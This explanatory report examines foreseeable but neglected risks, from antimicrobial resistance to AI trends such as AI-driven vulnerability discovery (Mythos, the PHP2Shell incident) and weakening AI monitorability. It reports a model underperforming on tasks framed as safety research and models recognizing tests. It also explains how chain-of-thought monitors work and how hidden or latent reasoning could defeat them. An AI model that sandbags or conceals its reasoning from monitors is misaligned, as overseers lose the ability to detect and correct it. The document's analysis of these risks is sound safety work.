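# Foreseeable but neglected risks from advanced AI, and how institutions can act on them early

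## What makes a risk foreseeable but neglected?

A foreseeable but neglected risk is a serious danger that grows from a visible trend, that credible people have warned about, and that has not had an adequate response. An unforeseeable shock is a damaging event that available knowledge gave no usable reason to expect. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could plausibly produce both. Its foreseeable dangers would extend changes that researchers already measure and argue about, such as people's weakening ability to check and correct what AI systems do.

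The idea of a visible but neglected danger is older than modern AI. Risk analysts, management scholars and political scientists each have their own term for something like it, though the terms are not quite interchangeable.

### Black swans, gray rhinos and predictable surprises

People often call a disaster a "black swan" after it happens. *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to Nassim Nicholas Taleb's *The Black Swan*, defines the term by three attributes. The event lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. It has an extreme impact. And once it has happened, people concoct explanations that make it look predictable. The name refers to Europeans' belief that all swans were white, which lasted until they reached Australia. Taleb adds that whether an event is a black swan depends on what the observer knows, so the same event can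 be unforeseeable to one person and foreseeable to another. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the people who planned them.

Michele Wucker coined "gray rhino" for a danger that people can see coming. In an interview with Carnegie Council (2017), Wucker called it the "love child of the black swan and the elephant in the room". Like a black swan, it has a big impact and gets too little attention, but it is highly probable and its outlines are visible. Unlike the elephant, it is charging, so the people in its path have to choose what to do. Wucker's examples include General Motors' ignition switches and Takata's airbags, where (by Wucker's account) people at every level of the company knew that something was very wrong and bet that they could get out of the way in time. The concept's weakness is that calling a danger a gray rhino assumes it is highly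 probable, and for many dangers the probability is what people disagree about.

The management scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins use the term "predictable surprise". Bazerman (2006), in *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise*, defines it as an event that catches an organization off guard even though its leaders had all the information they needed to anticipate it. MDWiki's *Predictable surprise* lists four conditions: at least some people know about the problem, it is getting worse, it will probably become a crisis eventually, and key decision-makers either do not prioritize it or respond too slowly to prevent severe damage. Leaders do not need to know the details of an event to anticipate it. Bazerman argues that nobody can say which climate disasters will come, when, or how large they will be, but that there is little doubt a large one is coming.

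Taleb and Bazerman disagree about whether the September 11 attack was foreseeable. Taleb argues that it was not, because if the risk had been reasonably conceivable on September 10, fighter planes would have circled above the towers, cockpits would have had locked bulletproof doors, and the attack would not have taken place. Bazerman argues that it was, citing what the US government already knew. Terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993. In 1994 hijackers tried to turn an Air France plane into a missile aimed at the Eiffel Tower. In 1995 officials learned of a failed plot to hijack eleven airliners and crash a light plane full of explosives into CIA headquarters. Official reports had also described how lax airport screening was.

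Much of the argument over whether a disaster was foreseeable depends on how narrowly the disaster is described. Bazerman concedes that arguably nobody could have known that terrorists would use four airplanes to attack New York and Washington, but the weakness in airline security that they exploited had been visible for years. A broad description is often enough for prevention, since a locked cockpit door also works against plots that nobody has thought of.

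### Creeping crises

Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, start from the build-up of a danger rather than from the event at the end of it. These three political scientists study how governments handle crises, and their definition of a "creeping crisis" has five parts:

1. It is a "threat to widely shared societal values or life-sustaining systems". A problem that hurts only one firm would not count.
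2. It "evolves over time and space". It can build for years, speed up, stall or go backwards, and it can start in one country or policy area and surface in another.
3. Precursor events foreshadow it. These are smaller incidents that come from the same underlying problem but are easy to treat as isolated, such as forest fires in the case of climate change.
4. It receives "varying degrees of political and/or societal attention". Experts may worry while politicians do not, or public concern may flare up and fade.
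5. Authorities deal with it only partly, or not enough. (The published definition has "impartially", which is evidently a slip for "partially".)

The definition combines the potential for damage, which is objective and accumulates whether or not anyone is looking, with attention, which is social and depends on what people notice and who persuades whom. A creeping crisis persists as long as attention lags behind the damage. Boin and colleagues also distinguish it from familiar, chronic problems such as poverty or congested roads. A creeping crisis is new and uncertain, and people may not yet agree that it is a crisis.

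They place the concept in a typology that Boin had drawn up earlier with Paul 't Hart, which sorts crises by how quickly they begin and how quickly they end:

| | Fast closure | Slow closure |
|---|---|---|
| Fast onset | Fast-burning | Long-shadow |
| Slow onset | Cathartic | Slow-burning, or creeping |

A fast-burning crisis, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, starts suddenly and is soon over. A long-shadow crisis also starts suddenly, but its consequences drag on. A cathartic crisis builds slowly, comes to a head and then resolves quickly. A slow-burning crisis has no clear beginning or end, and Boin and colleagues put climate change and COVID-19 in this category. They also suggest September 11 as the modern textbook example of a fast-burning crisis, although warnings went back to 1993. How a crisis is classified depends on when one considers it to have started. Anyone interested in prevention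 should count from when the danger begins to build, which may be long before the public notices.

### A worked case: antimicrobial resistance

Antimicrobial resistance is a useful case for studying how a trend, its warning signs and a weak response are related, because records of it go back decades. Bacteria that survive an antibiotic multiply, and in time the drug stops working. People have sped up this natural selection by overprescribing antibiotics and by giving them to livestock to promote growth. New drugs kept pace with resistance for a while. In her chapter of Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard's *Understanding the Creeping Crisis* (2021), Alina Engström dates the golden age of antibiotic discovery to between 1940 and 1960. Scientists discovered no new classes of antibacterial drugs between 1987 and 2011.

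Health agencies measure the trend, though imperfectly. According to PAHO's *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025), a release on World Health Organization (WHO) surveillance data, one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 resisted antibiotic treatment. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose in over 40% of the antibiotics monitored, by an average of 5–15% a year. The number of countries reporting data grew from 25 in 2016 to 104 in 2023, but about half of the 104 lacked the systems to generate reliable figures, and the countries with the largest problems could not properly assess their situation. Resistance is almost certainly rising, though these gaps make the exact rate uncertain.

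The precursor events are outbreaks. In the early 2000s a resistant strain of *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that can infect the blood, appeared sporadically across New York City. By 2005 it had turned up in France, in a patient who had been in a New York hospital, and in 2006 it spread through the Israeli health system, where the health ministry had no way to detect it. Pakistan reported 8,188 cases of typhoid fever between 2016 and 2018, of which 5,274 were extensively drug-resistant. Travelers carried the resistant strain to Britain and the United States. Engström observes that such events draw local leaders' attention, but that it fades as soon as they have contained the outbreak.

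Warnings about antimicrobial resistance came early, with a WHO resolution in 1998. In a 2016 review commissioned by the British government, the economist Jim O'Neill projected 10 million deaths a year by 2050 if the world did not act. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) has since provided a much more detailed estimate. *Synergistic potential of probiotics and bacteriophages in combating multidrug-resistant microbial infections* gives its 2021 figures as 4.71 million deaths associated with resistance, including 1.14 million directly attributable to it. Roughly speaking, these 1.14 million patients would have lived if the drugs had worked.

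The study's reference scenario projects 39.1 million deaths from resistance between 2025 and 2050, according to EconoTimes' *WHO Finds AMR Plans Lag as Study Projects 39.1 Million Deaths* (2026). That averages about 1.5 million a year, far below O'Neill's number even allowing for an increase over time. *The Global Impact of Bacterial Antimicrobial Resistance*, a commentary on the study, reports that deaths among children under five have fallen by more than half since 1990, while deaths among people over 70 have risen by 80%. A forecast can apparently be wrong by a large factor and still be right that a serious problem is coming.

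WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026) reports that 173 countries have a plan for antimicrobial resistance, up from 79 in 2017. But only 22% of countries report both the necessary funding and full implementation, and only 36% have a national reference laboratory that can test for the selected bacteria and fungi, against a global target of 80% by 2030. These figures come from governments' own survey answers, so if anything they probably overstate progress. Jean-Pierre Nyemazi, who heads the WHO's work on resistance, said in The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026) that the COVID-19 pandemic was very visible, whereas resistant infections have killed people for years without anyone raising the alarm as they should.

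### A three-part test

With the case in hand, it is possible to say more exactly what "foreseeable but neglected" means. A risk qualifies if:

1. the trend behind it is measurable;
2. credible people have forecast the harm; and
3. the response falls short of what the forecast calls for.

A trend is measurable if someone can take comparable readings at two dates and see a difference. The readings can be rough, as they are for resistance. Forecasters are credible if they know the subject and give reasons that others can check. They do not have to be unanimous or right about the size of the harm.

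Judging the response is the hardest part because it requires a benchmark. The best benchmark is a target the responsible bodies set themselves, such as the goal that 80% of countries have adequate laboratories. Without such a target, we have to compare what was done with what the forecasters recommended. People who reject the forecast will see nothing wrong with a weak response, so disputes about whether a risk is neglected often stem from disagreement about whether it is real.

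Antimicrobial resistance meets all three conditions. A black swan does not qualify because it has no measurable trend and no forecast. A danger supported only by theoretical argument, with no trend yet, does not qualify either, though it may still be serious. A risk also stops qualifying once the response to it is adequate.

Unlike Wucker's definition, the test does not require the harm to be highly probable. A severe harm with a one-in-ten chance could pass, so passing the test does not prove that the harm will happen.

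### Why the distinction matters in practice

There is little point in trying to predict a true shock. Taleb advises working on robustness to errors instead of on better predictions. In practice, robustness means things like spare capacity, backups and the ability to recover quickly. Preparing for one specific danger can backfire. Taleb's example is the Maginot Line, the wall that France built along the previous German invasion route and that Hitler's army went around.

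All of this also helps against a visible trend, but a visible trend leaves more options. People can track it, try to slow or stop it, and decide in advance what they will do when it reaches a certain point. Laboratories and surveillance track drug resistance, while vaccination, clean water and more careful prescribing help prevent it. A health ministry might also set a trigger in advance, deciding that doctors will switch to a different first-choice drug once resistance to the current one passes a stated level. Setting a trigger lets officials debate the decision while there is still time to do so properly. The equivalent in AI policy is the if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated measure if an AI system reaches a stated level of capability or risk.

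Anyone who mistakes a visible trend for a shock loses these options. The mistake also gives whoever failed to act an excuse. GARP, an association of risk professionals, quotes Wucker, who has lost count of the crises that people called black swans even though "warnings were plentiful". Boin and colleagues add that the excuse tends not to work for long. After a long build-up, leaders cannot easily argue that they had no time, and the public loses faith in them and in the institutions that were supposed to be watching.

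### Hindsight and sudden endings

One objection is that past disasters look more foreseeable than they were. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and Taleb makes it the third defining attribute of a black swan. The objection applies fairly to some of the writing on predictable surprises. Bazerman's list of warnings before September 11 was compiled afterwards, with knowledge of which clues mattered. Before the attacks, those clues were mixed in with many others, and Boin and colleagues note that other messages can bury the intelligence about an attack.

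Two precautions help against hindsight bias. The first is to count only forecasts published before the harm, such as the WHO's 1998 resolution on antimicrobial resistance. The second is to also record warnings that came to nothing, because someone who predicts disaster every year will eventually look prescient. Hindsight bias is less of a worry for AI harms that still lie ahead, but there are also no outcomes yet to check those forecasts against.

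A slow trend can also end in a sudden event. Keller, Yohe and Schlesinger (2007), in *Managing the risks of climate thresholds*, warn that the climate system can react abruptly, with only subtle warning signs before it crosses a threshold. Boin and colleagues expect a similar pattern in creeping crises, with slow accumulation followed by rapid escalation. Drawing on research into complex systems, they add that the last chance to intervene may come just when the system seems to be working perfectly.

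Such a risk is still foreseeable even if it ends suddenly, because people could see the trend even if they could not see the date. But the sudden ending is a strong reason not to wait for things to get bad before acting. Every institution needs some lead time between deciding to act and having a working measure in place. A country cannot build a reference laboratory in the week an outbreak starts, for example. If the final stage may be shorter than the lead time, institutions have to set their triggers for action well short of where anyone thinks the threshold is. And since the threshold may be closer than anyone thinks, some general robustness remains necessary even for dangers that everybody can see.

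### The AI terms

Wucker had already called AI a gray rhino in the Carnegie Council interview, though mainly because of its effect on jobs. Whether people can keep AI systems under control is a separate concern, and understanding it requires a few technical terms.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text and other data, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Nobody writes its behavior line by line, so developers have to test the finished model to find out what it can do and how it tends to act.

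An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as running code or using websites. Typically the model writes out an action, ordinary software executes it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to determine what to do next. An agent's mistake may be harder to catch in time than a chatbot's, because the agent may already have deleted a file or sent a payment before a person reads its output.

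The chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. Writing it helps the model with hard problems. People can also inspect it, which is useful because a model that is about to cheat on a task will sometimes write that down. However, the text may not be a complete or accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

Human oversight is people's ability to understand what an AI system does, detect problems, and change or stop it. Someone who can stop a system but cannot tell when to do so has very little oversight. Oversight can weaken without anyone intending it, for example when a system produces more work than its reviewers can read, or when organizations hand over decisions to AI one at a time. Researchers call this handover gradual disempowerment when it causes people to lose their influence over society as a whole.

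## Which AI risks fit this description?

The MIT AI Risk Repository groups 1,725 documented risks into 24 categories, and no government could prepare for all of them equally. One way to narrow the list is to ask experts which risks they expect to do the most harm. It also helps to check which risks already show a measurable trend, because experts can worry about things that nobody has yet observed.

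### What 272 experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 categories. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and then answer again. The three rounds ran in September 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. For each risk within their expertise, participants spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to estimate how severe the harm might be by 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the collapse of democratic norms on a civilizational scale.

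On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if organizations and governments carry on as they are. They put "dangerous capabilities" at 21.5%, and weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. Both estimates fell to 12% when the experts assumed cost-effective precautions, but five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

These numbers summarize beliefs. An average of 10% could mean that every expert said 10%, or that one in five said 50% and the rest said zero. Saeri and colleagues report that disagreement about severity was greatest at the extremes. The panel probably also leans toward worry, since some members nominated themselves and all rated subjects they specialize in. Research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than people with a track record of accurate forecasts do.

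The definition of catastrophe also matters, because it includes a $100 billion loss, which is far less severe than human extinction. Forecasting tournaments have produced probability estimates of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030, but those are for much larger disasters, such as one that kills 800 million people.

It would also be a mistake to combine the risks as if they were independent, because the categories overlap and a single AI-assisted attack could count under several of them. Doing so for 18 risks that each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe would put the chance of at least one at 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or about 85%. The study did not include a question about the combined probability, and its results do not imply one.

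The survey is more useful as evidence that credible people expect serious harm, and as a rough comparison between risks, though the comparison may underrate slow dangers. "Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked 20th in severity, but eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may not capture everything experts care about, and that its thresholds are easier to picture for security disasters than for gradual social change.

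In a 2026 editorial in *Science*, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, describe a slow danger. They argue that AI is advancing faster than people's understanding of how it works. At the same time, AI's understanding of people is growing, including its ability to model their fear, uncertainty and need for belonging, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*. "Without sustained efforts to keep AI intelligible", they write in a passage quoted by Pettersen (2026), in *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*, people may come to rely on systems they do not understand. Horvitz and West think that even partial understanding can be useful for oversight, so they do not ask for an explanation of every parameter. Their editorial is an opinion piece, and the trends it describes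 need separate evidence.

### Five trends

People have warned about five AI trends and tried to measure them, but the measurements vary a lot in quality. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined monitorability in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). The only measure of delegation is a proxy, Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), which tracks how often Americans use AI but not which decisions they hand over to it. Epoch AI, a research group, has figures on software flaws in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and on automated research in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026).

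The evidence is thinnest for the risk that models can recognize tests. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model performed worse when it believed a task was safety research. This shows that the way a task is framed can change a model's behavior, but not that the model recognized a test.

Some of the warnings came from inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in which they asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) discusses a call to action that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) had issued a month earlier. Part of the response came from Anthropic,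 whose CEO, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company would delay its next model. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026.

| Trend | Current measurement | Dated warning | State of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakening monitorability | AISI, December 2026: frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning | Horvitz and West, 2026: people's understanding of AI is falling behind | AISI finds that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning |
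| Delegation of decisions to AI | Gallup, November 2026: 16% of US employees use AI at work daily | Saeri and colleagues, September 2025 survey: overreliance ranks eighth among experts' top concerns | Saeri and colleagues describe mandatory standards, enforcement and liability rules for AI as nascent or absent |
| AI discovery of software flaws | Epoch AI, June 2026: serious flaws recorded at 21 organizations in May were 262% above the 2025 baseline | Five Eyes agencies, June 2026: AI is increasing the speed and scale of cyber threats | Restricted access and funded audits, but too few people to make repairs |
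| Automation of AI research | Epoch AI, October 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from a recent human-designed training method | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026: the world needs tools to pace automated AI development | Anthropic delayed one training run by at least six weeks |
| Tests that models can recognize | OpenAI, November 2026: GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of graded items framed as safety research, against 16% on matched capabilities tasks | Saeri and colleagues, September 2025 survey: a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, including deception and situational awareness | METR considers Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment |

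Monitorability and software flaws fit the description best. Automated research also fits, although the October measurement was low and newer models did better. Delegation and recognizable tests arguably meet the criteria for warning and response, but not yet the one for measurement. Of the five, software flaws have progressed furthest from forecast to actual event, so we can compare what people expected with what happened.

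### The warning about software flaws

To break into a program, an attacker needs a vulnerability (a flaw in the code) and an exploit (a way of using the flaw to do something the program should not allow). AI models had been getting better at finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits for some time. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that the institute has tracked these skills since 2023. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The new estimate raised the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released the same month, was another precursor to Mythos, and IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber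 Landscape* describes it as a notable jump.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model had independently found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic decided against a general release and instead started Project Glasswing, which let selected organizations use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers learned of them. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* lists Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia among the first members.

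Governments took the announcement seriously, but many security specialists were calmer. A month later, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that the early fears looked exaggerated. Outside tests suggested that a rival model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, was just as good at finding bugs and writing exploits. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that skilled people still had to direct the models and check their work.

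Epoch AI settled part of this dispute in its June review by looking at finding flaws separately from exploiting them. For exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people who saw no difference between the two models had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, or had used tests on which both models were already near the maximum score.

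The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. High-severity and critical flaws recorded at 21 organizations rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for running the model, and people who search much harder will find more flaws even with an older tool. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. Epoch AI nonetheless concluded that if such capabilities became widely available, defenders would probably have to patch software much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

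Restricting one model could only provide more time for that. Uren's interpretation is that by late June, the Five Eyes agencies no longer believed anyone could limit powerful hacking capabilities to well-intentioned users.

### The PHP emergency

In 2024 a core developer of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of the world's websites, noticed a bug in how the language handles memory. Somebody sketched a possible attack, but nobody found a concrete way to carry it out, and clearer problems took priority. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the security team then drew up several repairs, each with a drawback. One would have broken existing programs, another would have given attackers a new way to knock servers offline, and a third would have forced changes to thousands of extensions. The team worked by consensus and could not agree, so the work stalled and restarted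 for months.

The PHP Foundation, which funds much of this work, later called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed both the team's decision-making and its lack of resources. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* reports that the foundation had one full-time employee and 14 contractors, most of them part-time.

AI then made the old bug much more dangerous. On August 11, 2026, researchers at the security company Calif, auditing PHP with OpenAI's funding, reported a working attack with the same root cause. OpenAI independently reported that cause the same day, and the security company Wiz reported another attack route on August 24, according to the timeline in @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？*. All of them used AI, though people still did some of the work. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, a Wiz researcher told WIRED that the bug had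 gone unaddressed because an attacker could not use it, "at least, not a human one". The bug and a second memory flaw, together known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

The team planned to release a fix on October 22 but moved it to the 21st after the flaws' identifiers leaked on the 20th. Then Calif posted a video of its attack by mistake. Chainguard, a company with early access, also published repaired software too soon, which gave attackers a chance to study the fix before most users could install it. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attack attempts to October 17, so someone may have known of the flaws before the leak. Amazon detected the attempts but could not tell how the attackers had learned of the flaws, according to Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk*.

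### What helped, and what harm followed

Epoch AI and the Five Eyes agencies had both foreseen the general danger, warning that defenders would have less time, and PHP's developers had known about one of the flaws for two years. But no one could have used capability trends to predict the mistakes two companies made in the last hours before the release.

Several preparations probably helped. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) notes that Linux distributors received the patches in advance. The PHP team issued source-code fixes for three versions it no longer supported. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, switched on protections about nine hours before the public announcement, and Wiz had worked with Google Cloud, Microsoft and others on detection tools and temporary defenses. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) describes a new security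 team, funded by a grant obtained that spring, but the team's early work focused on the wider collection of PHP projects.

Old software was the biggest gap. Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world's websites* reports that about 27% of PHP sites still ran version 7 and 7.7% ran version 5. By one estimate it cites, more than 800,000 internet hosts used versions too old to receive a fix. Britain's cybersecurity agency urged organizations to consider taking systems offline if they could not fix them immediately. The British government took down 32 services, largely as a precaution, and Australia's cyber agency took down the site that carried its guidance.

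Attackers made millions of attempts, but the recorded harm is small by comparison. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reported that the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful exploitations by October 29. The most serious known case involved 25 Palo Alto Networks firewall and management servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell* describes how a suspected Chinese state group got into a US government-affiliated network on October 23–24 by combining PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw. The attackers had prepared separate memory profiles for nine versions of the firewall software, far more work than most criminals would do.

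About three weeks after the patch, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins and no sign of mass exploitation. Some experts thought the threat had been overblown, and in December Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The count may be low because the attack is much harder on a live website than in a demonstration, or because the patches, filters and shutdowns worked. Both could be true, and we can't tell from the published counts how much each contributed.

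The count may also be too low. One variant of the attack could read passwords and keys from a server's memory without running any code, and thieves often use stolen credentials weeks later, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* points out. On current evidence, defenders do have less time, as forecast, but the feared mass break-ins have not happened so far.

### Jumps and surprises of size

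Some changes in AI look like jumps with no precursor. Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, a simulated network attack from AISI, in three out of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. Anyone who counted only completed attacks would have seen no trend before the capability suddenly appeared.

Long tasks can produce this pattern even when the underlying skill improves steadily. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and a model has the same independent chance of getting each one right. At 80% per step, it completes about 1% of attacks. At 95% it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. Tests that give partial credit can reveal the improvement earlier, but only if someone has thought to test for the skill. ExploitBench, for example, scores models on how many of 16 intermediate capabilities they reach.

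Whether Mythos Preview was a jump depends partly on what counts as the trend. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that it fit the trend, given the time elapsed and developers' renewed ability to make models larger, but that it crossed a threshold at which cyber capabilities became scary.

More often, people see the direction of a trend but misjudge its size. AISI shortened its estimated doubling time for cyber capabilities by more than a third in three months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

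Mathematics was a bigger surprise. A clear precursor came in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. In November, AI settled how the number of steps needed to multiply two very large square matrices grows with their size n. Decades of research had reduced it from about n<sup>3</sup> to about n<sup>2.37</sup>, and many researchers expected the limit to be n<sup>2</sup>. The limit is n<sup>2.25</sup>, as Andreas Maier explained in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI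 Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved with AI the same month.

In the summer, it would have been reasonable to expect AI to solve more open problems, but harder to foresee that it would solve this many this soon. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason.

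Success in mathematics may not carry over to other work, since a computer can check many proofs but cannot check most business or policy decisions in the same way. People who have seen the same results can still differ by a decade or more on when they expect full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040.

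For an institution, misjudging the speed of a trend can be nearly as harmful as missing it. An eightfold increase in AI's cyber capabilities would take 24 months at the rate AISI estimated in November 2025, but only 14 months at the rate it estimated three months later. A ministry that needs 18 months to introduce a new safeguard would be in time under the first estimate but too late under the second.

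## Are AI systems becoming harder to monitor?

Monitorability is how well observers can tell from the available evidence what an AI system is doing and whether it is misbehaving. It matters most for AI agents, which can take more actions than anyone has time to read. As AISI describes, developers therefore often use a second AI model to monitor them. The monitor reads the agent's actions, its chain of thought or both, and can raise an alert or block the next step. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), many monitoring techniques are new and researchers understand their limits poorly.

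In May 2026 AISI forecast that this kind of oversight would erode. Its measurements from December allow a first check of the forecast.

### The May 2026 forecast

For *Loss of Oversight* (2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at AISI interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, nonprofits and universities. They examined five sources of evidence about what a model is doing:

- the model's behavior, in tests and in use;
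- its chain of thought;
- the activations and circuits inside it, meaning the numbers it computes and the pathways that connect them;
- its memory, which today's systems mostly keep as text;
- honesty training, which aims to make a model report its own misbehavior.

For each source, they asked which properties of current models make it useful and how those properties could disappear. They found more than twenty ways this could happen, which they call degradation pathways, and rated them for likelihood and severity.

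Jordan Taylor, the lead author, explains that "likely" means a 55–75% chance that a problem reaches its stated severity before AI fully automates AI research. Severity measures the damage to a single source of evidence. At the highest severity, a pathway would substantially compromise its source and leave no clear fallback. A pathway rated both likely and most severe would therefore probably ruin one way of monitoring models, which is a much narrower claim than a 55–75% chance of disaster.

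This forecast has some weaknesses. Its deadline is an event with no set date. It also holds only "absent effective intervention", so if oversight survives, its defenders can say that somebody intervened. Some of the decline had already begun. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the findings, noted that frontier models were increasingly able to recognize tests, so a further increase would support the forecast only modestly. Still, researchers can test the forecast's direction by measuring the same properties in successive models.

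AISI judged that existing techniques largely worked well on the systems available at the time, and Taylor personally rated oversight "Not great, not terrible". The concern was about what those techniques depend on.

### Why readable reasoning may not last

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it passes numbers through its layers once, in a forward pass. The number of layers is fixed, which limits how many steps of calculation a single pass can do in sequence. For a problem that needs more steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back on later passes, much as a person does long multiplication on paper. This written reasoning, called the chain of thought, is then part of the computation, so a monitor that reads it sees steps the model needs to solve the problem.

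On easier problems, the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning. If it does so anyway, that is only a tendency, which training can change.

Today's models produce readable reasoning as a by-product of how developers make them good at hard problems, and nothing guarantees that this will continue. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, AISI and elsewhere, made this point and called readable reasoning a unique but possibly fragile opportunity for safety.

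A model's written reasoning could become less useful for monitoring in several ways. The model may become able to do more in one pass, and so need to write less. It may gain enough control over its text to leave things out. Training may favor reasoning that looks good to a reader, or the text may drift into a private shorthand. The most drastic possibility is a latent reasoning architecture, in which a model carries its intermediate results forward as numbers and never turns them into words. The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether such architectures will become dominant.

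### What had changed by December

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

The most striking published change is that models can solve much harder problems without written working. AISI has a model answer competition mathematics problems without a chain of thought, then estimates how long a strong student would need for problems that the model gets right half the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model's release in September, gives AISI's result as 30.9 minutes for Astra, against 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the follow-up, gives December figures of about 40 minutes for Astra and at most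 6 for earlier models.

The September figures imply a roughly ninefold jump, and the December figures a roughly sevenfold one. AISI warned in September that the estimate for Astra might be too high, because some of the problems could have been in its training data. Silently solving half an hour's worth of competition mathematics also does not mean that a model can silently plan half an hour of any other kind of work. Even so, a jump this large between one model and the next is hard to explain as noise.

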